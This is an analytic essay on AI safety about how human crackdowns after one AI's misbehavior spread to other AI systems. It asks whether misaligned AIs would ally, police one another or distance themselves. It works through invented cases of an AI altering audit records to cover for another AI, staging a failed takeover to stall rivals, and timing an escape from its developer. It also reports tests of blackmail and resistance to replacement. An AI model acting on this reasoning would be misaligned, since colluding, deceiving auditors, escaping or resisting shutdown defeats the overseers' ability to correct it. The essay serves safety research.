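# How Human Responses to One AI's Misbehavior Link the Fates of Other AI Systems

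## The question and the terms it needs

When one AI system does something its makers didn't want, the people who respond often act on other AI systems too. They may retrain those systems, delay their release or write rules that cover them, whether or not those systems did anything wrong. This links the fates of AIs that have never had contact and may have quite different goals. People in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether this link would lead misaligned AIs to side with one another against humans, restrain one another, or keep apart.

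An invented case illustrates the problem. One company runs an AI that schedules freight. During training it picked up an unintended goal of keeping warehouses full, so it orders more stock than needed. A second company sells a tutoring AI that has come to pursue high quiz scores, so it makes its quizzes easier. Neither AI cares about the other's goal. An auditor catches the freight AI altering its records to hide the excess orders, and its maker retrains it. The tutoring company's managers read the news and retrain their AI too, to avoid a similar scandal. The tutor now sets fair quizzes, having lost its goal because of the freight AI's misbehavior.

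### Misaligned AI and warning shots

Both of these are misaligned AIs, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines misalignment more broadly, as any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. By that definition, an early chatbot that sent a user threats of blackmail and ruin was misaligned, since nobody intended the threats. It is much less clear that the chatbot had a goal. The narrower sense matters here because only a system with a goal can do better or worse by its own standards.

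For an AI that does have a goal, most of what people do after an incident is a loss. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and may overwrite the goal. Shutdown ends the pursuit of it. Tighter limits, such as closer monitoring or fewer tools, leave the goal in place but take away the means to achieve it. Delay postpones when the AI can act on it. These are losses even if the AI feels no fear and has no wish to live. For example, retraining is a loss for an AI that wants only high quiz scores because it will then get fewer of them.

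It is doubtful that any AI in use today has goals that last long enough for this to matter. According to Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, no study has demonstrated that a released frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) holds a durable objective opposed to human control. In staged tests, though, models have concealed their capabilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion to satisfy goals under pressure. An AI whose goal ends with a conversation loses nothing if its maker retrains it next month, so the rest of this report applies only to AIs whose goals outlast a conversation.

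The discovery of the freight AI's false records is a warning shot, meaning an incident short of catastrophe that shows people an AI danger and may move them to act. Many incidents prompt no action. In August 2025, *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, listed models that had cheated on coding problems, tried to escape from test servers and attempted blackmail in laboratory settings, and described humanity's response as "a collective shrug". Developers have responded more strongly since then. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had halted development of its models twice in three months over the conduct of its agents.

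Whether an event counts as a warning shot is partly a matter of interpretation. The essayist Gwern, whom a commenter quotes in the discussion of *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, observed that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible happened, one person sees a narrow escape and another sees a minor bug for the engineers to patch. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an event has to be sudden, vivid and outside what people thought plausible if it is to alarm them and lead to action. People also have to attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible, and direct their hostility at further AI development. Finally, somebody needs to have a policy ready, with well-placed advocates.

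### How far a response reaches

When people respond to an AI's misbehavior, the spread is the share of that response that also falls on AIs that took no part. It runs from 0, when the response falls only on the offender, to 1, when the other AIs receive the full response too. In the invented case, the spread from the freight AI to the tutor is 1 because both companies retrained in full. If the tutoring company had made a correction half as thorough, the spread would have been about 0.5. The number is rough because there is no standard way to compare different kinds of response, such as a retraining and a three-month delay. It also doesn't measure how severe the response is, so even a mild response can have a spread of 1.

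Spread need not be the same for every bystander. A response can reach:

- the offending model, with all its running copies;
- the same developer's other models, which often have training methods, data and staff in common with it;
- rivals' models;
- models that nobody has built yet.

It is hard to tell from outside whether the response to one company's AI has spread to a rival's models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, paused some of its training in 2026 after OpenAI had done so. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also taken unauthorized actions, so its pause is not clear evidence of spread.

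Future models are a stranger case, because delaying one takes nothing from a model already in service and may even keep that model in service longer. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, by at least six weeks. This does not count as a response to misbehavior, since, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company's chief executive stressed that no security incident had prompted it. A misaligned AI loses from a delay to its successor only if it expects the successor to carry on its goal, and it gains if it expects a replacement with other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a test in which a variant of OpenAI's o1 model tried to overwrite its successor's weights, so the idea that a model might act as though its successor mattered is not pure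 speculation.

### Four ways a response spreads

When one AI misbehaves, people may infer that other AIs share the fault. Developers train large models in broadly similar ways, so a defect in one is evidence about the rest. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that if severe misalignment is found in any company's frontier model, other developers should explain in their own risk reports why they do not expect it in their models, because its theoretical causes are not specific to one company's way of training. One such cause is reward misspecification, which means scoring a model in training on a measure that only roughly matches what people want.

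Some made-up figures show how strong the inference can be. Suppose the tutoring company's engineers think there is a 20 percent chance that the industry's usual training method is bad, meaning that half the models it produces have hidden goals. If the method is sound, only 2 percent do. Before the freight scandal, the chance that their tutor has a hidden goal is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 12 percent. The freight AI's hidden goal is much more likely if the method is bad, so by Bayes' rule the news raises the engineers' estimate that the method is bad from 20 to about 86 percent. The chance that the tutor has a hidden goal is now 0.86 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.02, or about 43 percent, though nobody has examined the tutor. If the two companies had used unrelated methods, the figure would have stayed at 12 percent. A thorough audit of the tutor could also bring it back down, so this kind of spread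 responds to evidence.

How wide the inference goes depends on how well people understand what went wrong. After fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a silver-plated wire near a leaky coolant line. Knowledge that specific tells an engineer which other capsules need work. AI developers, on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, cannot do a failure analysis of that kind, and instead retrain until the bad behavior is rare. If that is right, nobody can say which other models are free of the fault, and a cautious response has to be broad. (An incautious one can be nothing at all, for the same reason.)

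People may also blame "AI" as a whole without any such reasoning, holding the freight scheduler and the tutor alike responsible. Researchers who study industries use the term "reputation commons" for a reputation that firms in an industry share because outsiders cannot tell them apart. The LessWrong post gives the example of armed robots in police work. Footage of one confronting a crowd might produce a backlash against AI in general, even if the most advanced AI models had little to do with it, or the public might blame only the manufacturer and the police department. Blame can also fall on a target that somebody had already picked. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the United States, which responded to the September 11 attacks by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, as some officials had already wanted to do. They think politicians could similarly use a minor disaster caused by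 a weak AI to ban far stronger ones.

Lawmakers write rules that bind every member of a class, regardless of its record. According to Business Standard, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, attack their own models in tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. One model's offense could affect the whole class through these laws, even though they do not penalize the offense itself. If a legislature tightened one of them after a freight scandal, the stricter rules would also apply to the tutor, provided the tutor's maker fell inside the class. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes principles for legislation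 on AI developers. He wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier and would let regulators set the exact line, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, an article in the Chinese edition of a Ukrainian news site.

The most direct route is an agreement among developers to pause together. If several companies promised that all would stop training whenever one of them found a model resisting its overseers, the spread to each signatory would be 1 by design, and a clean audit would not help the others. By the end of 2026 the industry had taken some steps toward joint action, but not a pact of this kind. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development in September. Six companies that signed an accord with the White House have since accepted the same safety controls on the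 same deadlines, including an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Authorities could treat a private pact among competitors to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether one would be lawful, according to UA.News.

Only the blame route looks much like punishment. Collective punishment is a penalty imposed on a whole group for what some of its members did, often in the hope that the members will keep each other in line. The tutoring company retrained its product as a precaution, with no thought that the tutor might have stopped the freight AI. The tutor's loss is the same either way, but research on punishers who want a group to police itself applies only partly to engineers who want a safe product.

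An incident can also help rival AIs. If the freight company has to take its scheduler out of service, some of its customers will go to a competitor. OpenAI said that its pause in September hurt its competitive position, Business Standard reports, and it is a familiar point in the industry that a company that stops while others continue falls behind. A rival's misaligned AI could therefore come out of the incident with more users and more influence. The tutor gains nothing this way, since it does not compete for freight. The spread leaves out these gains because it counts only the share of the response that falls on bystanders, and an AI's real stake in another's capture is the balance of the harm and the gains. Some incidents may even help AI developers in general. The LessWrong post expects that people would respond to a pandemic that began with AI misuse partly by using more AI, for instance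 to monitor gene synthesis.

### Linked fate and common interest

Two tenants live one above the other and share a boiler. If the upstairs tenant meddles with it and it breaks, both flats go cold. The tenants have a linked fate, meaning that what happens to one changes what happens to the other, whatever either of them wants. Two parties have a common interest when they prefer the same joint course of action, which linked fate does not guarantee. Both tenants may prefer to leave the boiler alone. But if the upstairs tenant likes the flat very warm and the downstairs tenant likes it cool, the downstairs tenant may prefer to report the meddling, or to pay for a separate boiler and let the neighbor face the landlord alone.

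High spread gives the freight AI and the tutor a linked fate. There are three rival views about what else it gives them.

If people clamp down on every AI whenever they catch one misbehaving, misaligned AIs share an interest in making people less able to catch any of them. *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that capable AIs with different goals would ally against humans. It disputes a proposal to play such AIs off against each other. Under that proposal, systems misaligned with humanity are probably also misaligned with one another, so overseers might arrange matters so that each does best by betraying the rest and cooperating with people. In a human group, the predicted alliance would be a form of closing ranks, in which members protect an offender or join in resisting the punisher.

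Mutual restraint starts from the same facts. The tutor lost its goal because the freight AI was reckless, so it would have done better to stop the freight AI beforehand or report it before the scandal grew. This is in-group policing, in which members of a group restrain, punish or report their own offenders. It doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, because the tutor is hurt by the freight AI's exposure, and a freight AI that hid its misconduct would serve the tutor as well as an honest one. A misaligned AI that wanted to restrain another might settle for teaching it to avoid detection, which an auditor would find hard to distinguish from closing ranks.

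The third possibility is distancing, which means showing that one differs from the offender so that less of the response falls on oneself. This helps only if people are prepared to make a discriminating response, one that treats those who behaved well, or who helped, better than the offender. A tutor with nothing to hide could distance itself by asking for an audit, but an audit of the misaligned tutor in the example would find the easy quizzes.

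Choosing between these answers requires evidence on two questions: how far responses to one AI's misbehavior spread to others, and what those affected then do. If the responses hardly spread at all, the tutor has no stake in the freight AI and the second question hardly arises. If they spread widely, all three answers remain possible, and only evidence of what those affected do can decide between them. The record of AI incidents provides direct evidence on the first question. There is little direct evidence on the second, apart from tests of how models treat one another, because no study has yet found lasting goals in a released model. The rest of the evidence comes from villagers under reprisals, laboratory volunteers who share a fine, and chemical companies after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. It applies to AIs only by analogy, and the analogy is loose in important ways. Villagers and chemical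 executives can usually talk to each other, remember the last reprisal and know who belongs to their group, but an AI on one company's servers may be unable to do any of these things.

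## What one AI stands to lose when another is caught

In the invented case, the tutoring AI lost its goal because an auditor caught the freight AI. If misaligned AIs in general face losses like that, they might seem to have a common stake against humans. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. When people catch one AI misbehaving, their response spreads to other AIs.
2. Those AIs can foresee this.
3. The loss matters to them.
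4. AIs can affect one another's conduct, for instance by helping to hide it.
5. So misaligned AIs will side together against humans.

The first four are factual claims, which may be true of some AIs and false of others. The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four are true, because AIs whose fates are linked can still have different interests.

### Whether responses spread

People have to respond to an incident before their response can affect other AI systems. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will ever prompt an adequate response, partly because the incident has to happen while people can still act on it. Later sections cover how people have responded.

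When people do respond seriously to one AI's misbehavior, how far the response spreads to other AIs should depend on how similar the AIs are, and there are good reasons to expect them to be similar. Training a frontier model costs far more than running one, so a company that has trained a model will probably run many copies and adapt it to new jobs. Most other organizations will find it cheaper to license that model than to build their own. The few that build a rival have reason to imitate a method that already works, because a failed training run is so expensive. Once developers use AIs to help build the next generation, flaws may also carry over from one generation to the next. If AIs are similar in these ways, a broad response to one AI's fault is reasonable.

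Some AI safety researchers accept that AI systems will have similar algorithms but doubt that they will have much else in common. Developers fine-tune their models (train them further for a particular job) on very different data. Two AIs with the same algorithms might therefore differ in whether they have a hidden goal.

Similar AIs may also have similar goals. Copies of a single model probably have the same unintended goal, and they might cooperate because of it even if no crackdown threatened them. For separate AIs with different goals to have a common stake, their training has to be similar enough that a fault in one suggests a fault in the others, yet still leave each with a different goal. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay about bargaining with AIs that hide their goals and act strategically to further them, considers one way this could happen. A misaligned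 AI's goal may be a random draw from the many goals consistent with good performance in training. If so, one flawed training method would produce a series of misaligned AIs that want different things.

### Whether the others would foresee the loss and care about it

The tutor can foresee a loss only if it knows that people class it with the freight AI. A comment on Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives one reason to doubt that it would. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The commenter notes that much software handles each request separately and then forgets it. An AI that ran this way might assess a treatment plan for a patient in intensive care and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building, with no memory of the patient. It wouldn't know the date, who had sent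 the request or whether anyone was watching, so it could hardly follow news of a scandal in freight software.

That is a fair description of a tutor that answers one question at a time, but not of an agent, an AI that works on a task for hours or days with notes and web access. An AI may also learn of a crackdown from its training data, without following the news. Redwood Research suggests training an AI on documents about any bargain people make with it, so that it knows the terms in later conversations. Articles about past crackdowns could reach future AIs the same way, without anyone intending it.

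LawAI, an institute that studies law and artificial intelligence, describes a test that bears on whether the loss would matter. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 received information that it faced shutdown and replacement by an AI with different goals, it tried to blackmail the human decision-maker 96 percent of the time. So the prospect of replacement can change what an AI does, at least in a staged test. But that threat was direct, and the AI could respond to it immediately. The tutor faces a possible loss some months away, through another company's product. An AI could also resist its own replacement within one conversation without having any goal that outlasts the conversation.

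Wheaton argued in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that AIs would seldom acquire such goals. In deceptive alignment, an AI with a goal of its own understands that it is in training and plays along so that it can defect later. Wheaton thought that a model's early training on text should teach it what its developers want before it develops long-term goals or becomes aware of its own situation, and that long-term goals are much harder to train. The argument predates the blackmail test, which weakens but does not refute it.

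Even an AI with a lasting goal may have little to lose from a crackdown. Redwood Research expects an early misaligned AI to foresee that more capable successors will soon make it obsolete. A crackdown would prevent only what it could have achieved before then, which may not be much for a model with six months left in service.

A very powerful AI might have little to lose when another AI is caught. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could no longer stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, once it was acting against them. Such an AI has no need to fear the response to another AI's blunder. They also think any disaster that serves as a warning would almost necessarily come from a much weaker AI. The AIs with the most at stake would therefore be those strong enough to expect a future but weak enough for people to retrain.

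### Whether AIs can affect one another's conduct

Some AIs can help or hinder each other. Developers sometimes use one AI to monitor another, and the monitor could keep quiet about what it sees. An AI that writes software for its developer could leave security holes that a later AI might use. Redwood Research mentions both possibilities, along with deliberately poor safety research. These opportunities mostly arise inside one company. The freight AI and the tutor run on different companies' servers, so unless one can reach the other's systems, the tutor can only change how people see the tutor itself.

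Ruthenis describes a theory of how AIs could coordinate without any contact. According to the theory, there is usually a best way to reason from given facts to a given goal, so highly capable AIs would converge on the same ways of reasoning. Each could then predict the others by examining itself, much as a person could predict an exact copy. An AI that decided to join a conspiracy and share the gains fairly would know that the others had decided the same. It would not benefit from planning to betray the others, since it would have to expect them to plan the same.

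This would need AIs that began with different goals and have different information to converge to a very high degree. Humans reason in broadly similar ways and still fail to make deals that would benefit both sides. Even identical copies can come into conflict if each wants something for itself. Ruthenis finds the theory plausible but doesn't base the case for an alliance on it.

### What the tutor should do

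Suppose all four claims are true of the tutor and the freight AI, and the tutor can reach the freight company's systems. Using invented figures, let L = 100 be the loss of everything the tutor could achieve for its goal, q = 0.5 the chance that the freight AI misbehaves and people catch it, and s = 0.6 the spread. If the tutor stays silent, its expected loss is q × s × L = 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30.

The tutor can do better by distancing itself. Suppose it can reduce the spread to 0.2 by accepting closer monitoring, but loses 5 because it has to make its quizzes a little harder. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, plus 5, for a total of 15. Distancing would be worthwhile as long as the tutor gave up less than 20 to do it. If its maker is about to replace it anyway and it has only 20 left to lose, its expected loss is 6 if it stays silent and 7 if it distances itself, so it should do nothing.

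Covering for the freight AI means, say, altering the records that the auditor will read. Suppose that this cuts the chance of discovery from 0.5 to 0.4, so that the expected loss from the freight AI falls to 24. There is also a 0.1 chance that people catch the tutor altering the records, in which case it takes the full response itself, for an expected loss of 10. The total is 34, which is worse than silence. (The sum slightly overstates the loss because the tutor can't lose its goal twice. If the two discoveries are independent, the correct figure is 31.6, still worse than silence.)

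Covering leaves the tutor worse off than silence because it reduces the tutor's expected loss by 6 but adds 10 from the risk that the tutor is itself discovered. Covering would be better for the tutor if the chance of that discovery were below 6 percent. Even if the response fell in full on every AI, covering would only match silence, with an expected loss of 50 either way (40 + 10 for covering).

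The tutor could also report the freight AI. Discovery is then certain, and the tutor's loss depends on r, the spread that remains after the report. If people credit the tutor for coming forward, r might be 0.1 and the loss 10. If they retrain it as they would have done anyway, r is 0.6 and the loss is 60, twice the expected loss from silence. In general, the expected loss is r × L from reporting and q × s × L from silence, so reporting is better only when r is less than q × s, which is 0.3 here. Reporting is better than distancing only when r is below 0.15.

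Given these figures, the tutor should report the freight AI if it can count on getting credit for doing so, and distance itself from the freight AI if it can't. Siding with the freight AI is a poor choice even though their fates are linked.

### What the other AI's success is worth

The tutor may also care whether the freight AI succeeds, which the calculation so far has ignored. If the freight AI gained control of a large budget, it might spend some of it on the tutor's quizzes in return for past help, or it might use the tutor's servers to track inventory instead. Suppose that the freight AI succeeds whenever people don't catch it, and that its success is worth 50 to the tutor in the friendly case and −50 in the hostile case. The tutor then loses 30 − 0.5 × 50 = 5 by staying silent in the friendly case, and 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 55 in the hostile case.

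| What the tutor does | Cost if success is worth 0 | Cost if it is worth +50 | Cost if it is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 30 | 5 | 55 |
| Distances itself | 15 | −10 | 40 |
| Covers for the freight AI | 34 | 4 | 64 |
| Reports it and gets credit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reports it without credit | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A negative cost is a gain. The spread is the same in every column, but the tutor's best choice varies a good deal. When the freight AI's success is worth +50, covering beats silence by only 1, and distancing beats both. The tutor then does best to make sure nobody associates it with the freight AI, while hoping that the freight AI gets away with it. When the success is worth −50, reporting is better than silence for any r below 0.55, so the tutor has good reason to report even if it expects only modest credit.

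Covering for the freight AI would be better for the tutor than distancing itself only if the freight AI's success were worth more than 190 to the tutor, nearly twice what the tutor could ever achieve by itself. (If the tutor could do both at once, a success worth more than 80 would be enough.) The threat of a crackdown on both AIs can't make the success worth that much. The extra value would have to come from what the AIs could gain by acting together, and the tutor would need some assurance that the freight AI would share it.

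### Restraint when there are several bystanders

Instead of reporting a reckless AI, another AI might block its access to some system or persuade it to stop. Suppose there are six AIs and one of them is reckless. Each of the other five faces an expected loss of 30, as the tutor did, and whichever AI stops the reckless one would lose 50 by doing so. Stopping it would save the five 150 in total, but each would save only 30 for itself, less than the 50 it would lose by acting. So each will wait for another to do it. Economists call this a free-rider problem.

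If the five could share the burden, each would give up 10 and save 30. They would have to find one another, agree on the shares and make sure that everybody contributed. Finding one another is especially hard for AIs that are hiding their goals from people, because an AI that reveals itself to a potential partner also gives that partner something to report. They would not need to coordinate if one AI had much more at stake than the rest. A model from the same developer as the reckless one might face nearly the whole response, and it would act alone if its expected loss were above 50. The next section covers theories of in-group policing, which deal with how groups get their members to bear such burdens.

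Covering for the freight AI is no easier to organize. If the tutor does it, the expected loss of each of the other four bystanders falls by 6. But people might catch the tutor, and the spread of that second scandal would add an expected 6 to each one's loss, so the four gain nothing overall. The tutor is 4 worse off than if it had stayed silent. Only the freight AI gains, because its chance of losing 100 falls by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 to it. Both AIs would benefit if the freight AI gave the tutor something worth between 4 and 10 in return, but the tutor would have to trust it to keep this private bargain.

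### Acting before the crackdown

Linked fates can also give an AI a reason to act sooner. Suppose a misaligned AI is considering an attempt to copy itself out of its maker's control. The attempt is worth 25 to it now, or 40 if it waits until it is more capable. If people crack down on another AI in the meantime, a spread of 0.6 cuts the later value by 60 percent, to 16. When the chance of a crackdown is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 16 = 28, so the AI is better off waiting. At a chance of 0.7, waiting is worth 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 16 = 23.2, so it is better off acting now. The two options are worth the same at a chance of 0.625.

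A small change can move the estimate across that line. Suppose each of five other AIs has a 13 percent chance of setting off a crackdown before this one is ready. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one crackdown is about 50 percent. If each chance rises to 18 percent, the combined chance rises to about 63 percent and the AI stops waiting. A failed attempt by one AI might raise the others' estimates by more than that, so one attempt could set off several.

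The first AI to try will usually be the one that most overestimates its chances. Suppose that six AIs would each need ten years of preparation to succeed, and that each estimates this period with a typical error of two years. The lowest estimate will be around 7.5 years. Among a thousand AIs it will be around 3.6 years, and an attempt after less than four years is likely to fail. An early attempt warns people while the AI is too weak to do as much harm as it could later, and they benefit from this warning, although a failed attempt might still do serious harm. A careful misaligned AI has more to fear from its reckless peers the more of them there are.

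The calculation assumes that the AIs make independent errors. Copies of one model would make much the same errors, so they might all wait and then act together. For this reason, researchers who expect AIs to be very alike have argued that a deceptive AI is unlikely to give any warning. Others reply that even if AIs are very alike, an incompetent one may still blunder, or people may catch a deceptive one in training.

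An AI might even set off a crackdown deliberately. Some people who write about warning shots have suggested that an AI could stage a failed takeover so that people halt other companies' training runs, while it prepares the real attempt from servers where it has already copied itself. In this report's figures, an offender loses 100 and each bystander loses 60, so this would make sense only for an AI that could escape most of the response to its own misconduct. The higher the spread, the more such an AI could harm its rivals this way.

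A staged failure could also mislead developers. If a weak safety method appeared to have stopped the attempt, they might keep trusting it with more capable AIs. An investigator therefore has to ask whether the offending AI could have foreseen the response and wanted it.

### The case for an alliance

Ruthenis's main argument for an alliance, which doesn't depend on spread, is that powerful parties often cooperate to exploit weaker ones even when they hate each other, as rival colonial powers and feuding oligarchs have done. Ruthenis proposes that this happens because the powerful negotiate with each other faster and more often than they do with the weak, so their bargains come to suit them at the expense of those left out of the negotiations.

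Ruthenis compares humans who try to set misaligned AIs against each other to a tribe that tries to do the same with two industrial nations by offering to lead one into a trap on the other's behalf. The offer is decent, but the two nations meet many times on other business before the tribe next meets the nation it approached. One side reveals the scheme to score a point in another dispute, and the threatened nation then makes a better offer than the tribe could.

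The alliance would still have to divide the gains. Ruthenis suggests that very capable AIs might do this by learning to specify their goals exactly, building a successor that pursues a weighted combination of them, and giving it all their resources. Humans couldn't join such an agreement, since by assumption they don't know how to specify their own values or check those of an AI. If it worked, each AI could rely on getting a share of a very large prize, which is what would make covering worthwhile in the table above. Ruthenis concedes that a partner might sabotage the joint successor during construction, but replies that humans sometimes manage comparable projects, such as international treaties.

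One commenter disputed the history, saying that the colonial powers fought each other constantly and cooperated little, and that local peoples took sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and the commenter thinks this was probably due in large part to their choice of allies. When Ruthenis asked how often the colonized ended up better off, the commenter granted that in general they didn't. The commenter expects AIs that are partly aligned with people to form a coalition around humanity, which would force the misaligned ones to form a counter-coalition. The commenter compares the counter-coalition to the Axis powers in the Second World War, and thinks those powers would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won.

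Historical examples probably can't settle this question, since they exist on both sides. It matters more whether AIs would communicate better with one another than with humans. An AI that learned language from human writing can talk to people about as well as it can talk to another company's AI, and in most cases it can reach people much more easily. The advantage Ruthenis describes is more plausible for AIs far beyond human ability, especially if they could pass hidden messages in ordinary text, so the argument is weaker for the AIs of the next few years than for the ones that may follow.

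### Whether people would reward an informer

Redwood Research thinks that an early misaligned AI with less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future might do better to side with people than with later AIs. A later AI could reward its help only if that AI was misaligned, gained control, and then saw some reason to reward help it had never agreed to reward. People can make an explicit offer now. Redwood Research proposes that a developer pay the AI by donating to a foundation whose trustees have a duty to further the AI's interests. In return, the AI would stop sabotaging safety work, demonstrate its own misalignment, and disclose the security holes and collusion signals it knows about.

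A payment can make up for a high spread. In the example, the tutor loses 60 by reporting without credit and 30 by staying silent, so a payment worth more than 30 would make reporting the better choice. If the tutor sees only an even chance of receiving the payment, the offer has to be worth more than 60. Redwood Research says that a higher offer can compensate for doubt about whether people will keep their word, but that an implausibly high one may itself be hard to believe.

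The doubt is well founded. An AI can't sign a contract, and by default it forgets a negotiation that the humans remember. If the talks fail, people know that it is misaligned and it has gained nothing by telling them. *Making deals with early schemers* argues that this problem can probably be overcome, particularly for AIs that are content with a modest share of resources. A comment on the AI Alignment Forum version is more optimistic, estimating that a very small fraction of all future resources would be enough to buy off such AIs. It also suggests that developers vary the training data, and the order in which models see it, from one generation to the next, so that successive misaligned AIs are less likely to have the same goals. An early AI could then expect less from its successors. The same measure might also reduce the spread of suspicion between generations, because a fault in one would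 be weaker evidence of a fault in the next.

This works only if people can tell true accusations from false ones. An AI that knows informers get credit has a motive to accuse innocent rivals, and an auditor judging systems too complex to understand may credit whichever AI is more persuasive, so an honest informer can't be sure of its reward. In the example, where the tutor loses 10 if it reports and gets credit and 60 if it reports and doesn't, it should report only if it thinks credit is more than 60 percent likely. If it could distance itself instead, that threshold rises to 90 percent.

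## Theories of collective punishment

Theories of collective punishment start from the same gap in knowledge that makes informers useful. An outsider may know that someone in a group did wrong without knowing who, while the members often know.

### Why punish a group at all?

*Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (Miceli and Segerson, 2004) compares two policies for an authority that knows only that an offender belongs to a certain group. The authority can investigate and punish a single suspect, who may be the wrong person, or punish the whole group. Punishing the whole group always reaches the offender and saves the cost of an investigation, but it also hurts all the innocent members.

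Suppose first that the authority wants fairness, meaning that the offender gets a penalty that fits the offense. In an invented example with one offender in a group of five, the authority gains 100 if the offender receives the fitting penalty and loses 15 for each innocent person who receives it. Punishing all five is worth 100 − 4 × 15 = 40. Punishing one member at random is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 15 = 8 on average, a fifth as much, so an authority that thinks a random pick worthwhile should prefer to punish everyone. A good investigation makes it better to punish only the suspect. If investigating reduces the value by 10 and finds the right person 90 percent of the time, punishing the suspect is worth 90 − 1.5 − 10 = 78.5. If the investigation is right only half the time, the value falls to 32.5 and punishing everyone is better again.

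Miceli and Segerson find that when the aim is deterrence, group punishment never does better than individual punishment, even though more people face a penalty. Someone considering an offense weighs the gain against the expected penalty. In a group of five with one offender, fining every member 20 and fining one randomly chosen member 100 both give the offender an expected fine of 20, and the innocent members together expect to pay 80. If an investigation identifies the offender 80 percent of the time, a fine of 25 on the suspect deters just as well, and the innocent members together expect to pay only 5. The authority can therefore always match group punishment by drawing lots, and it can do better whenever it can afford an investigation that is more accurate than chance.

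Miceli and Segerson think this explains why group punishment was common in ancient societies, which wanted revenge in proportion to the harm and had no police to investigate. The code of Hammurabi, for instance, let a robbery victim who couldn't identify the robber claim compensation from the city where the robbery happened. But Lanni (2017), in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, argues that the Athenians saw such penalties mainly as a practical tool rather than as revenge, and used them fairly rarely.

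The calculation suggests that people might readily act against AIs as a group, because hidden goals are hard to detect and few people would count harm to an innocent AI, although they would count the loss to its users. But Miceli and Segerson assume a single offender hiding among innocents. After an AI incident, people will often know which system was responsible, as the auditor did with the freight AI, but not how many other systems have the same flaw, so they would retrain the tutor because it might have the flaw too.

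Not all punishers weigh costs and benefits so carefully. According to Dillbary and Miceli (2023), who explain the logic of collective liability without recommending it, enforcers who apply collective sanctions often act from self-interest and bigotry. An AI developer might similarly use a competitor's scandal to push for rules that would hurt its other competitors most. A bystander AI could do little about such a response, because the response would not depend on the AI's conduct.

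### Making the group do the policing

In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that an authority may punish a group because its members are well placed to identify, monitor and control a wrongdoer, even if it doesn't think they are responsible for the wrong. The threat of a penalty gives them a reason to use that position. Under old English law, for example, the residents of a village where a robbery took place had to pursue the robber and compensate the victim if they failed to find him.

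*Criminal conflict as collective punishment* considers this explanation and two others for why people take revenge on an offender's whole group. The avengers may be unable to tell which member did it, or they may think that hurting those close to the offender will hurt the offender more. Based on historical incidents and recent case studies, the paper finds the wish to make the group police itself the most compelling of the three. Hurting an AI by hurting others would work only if it cared what happened to them, and the freight AI would lose nothing when people retrained the tutor.

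Group members who want to escape a collective penalty have a reason to hand over somebody, but not necessarily the guilty person. Miceli and Segerson point out that without independent evidence, the result may be no better than drawing lots. They do think that group liability can help when members know who is guilty. In the American case *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a patient injured during an operation could collect from several health professionals for the negligence of one of them. The professionals presumably knew who it was but were reluctant to say.

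The law professor Saul Levmore suggested going further by threatening each defendant in such a case with liability beyond the patient's actual damages unless the group identified the person responsible. This would give the innocent defendants more reason to speak and the guilty one more reason to confess. But if nobody did either, the innocent would pay heavily, so Miceli and Segerson consider the proposal impractical. A threat to retrain every AI unless one of them exposed the culprit would have the same drawback, and the AIs might not know which of them was responsible.

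### Compliance or revolt

A penalty on a group gives its members a reason to control one another, but they may not use that control as the punisher hopes. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn analyzed their choices in formal models published in 1988 and 1990. In an invented example of the logic, ten inmates share a prison dormitory where smoking is banned. Each inmate who smokes gains 6 points, but for every smoker, the guards take away privileges from the whole dormitory, and all ten inmates lose 1 point each.

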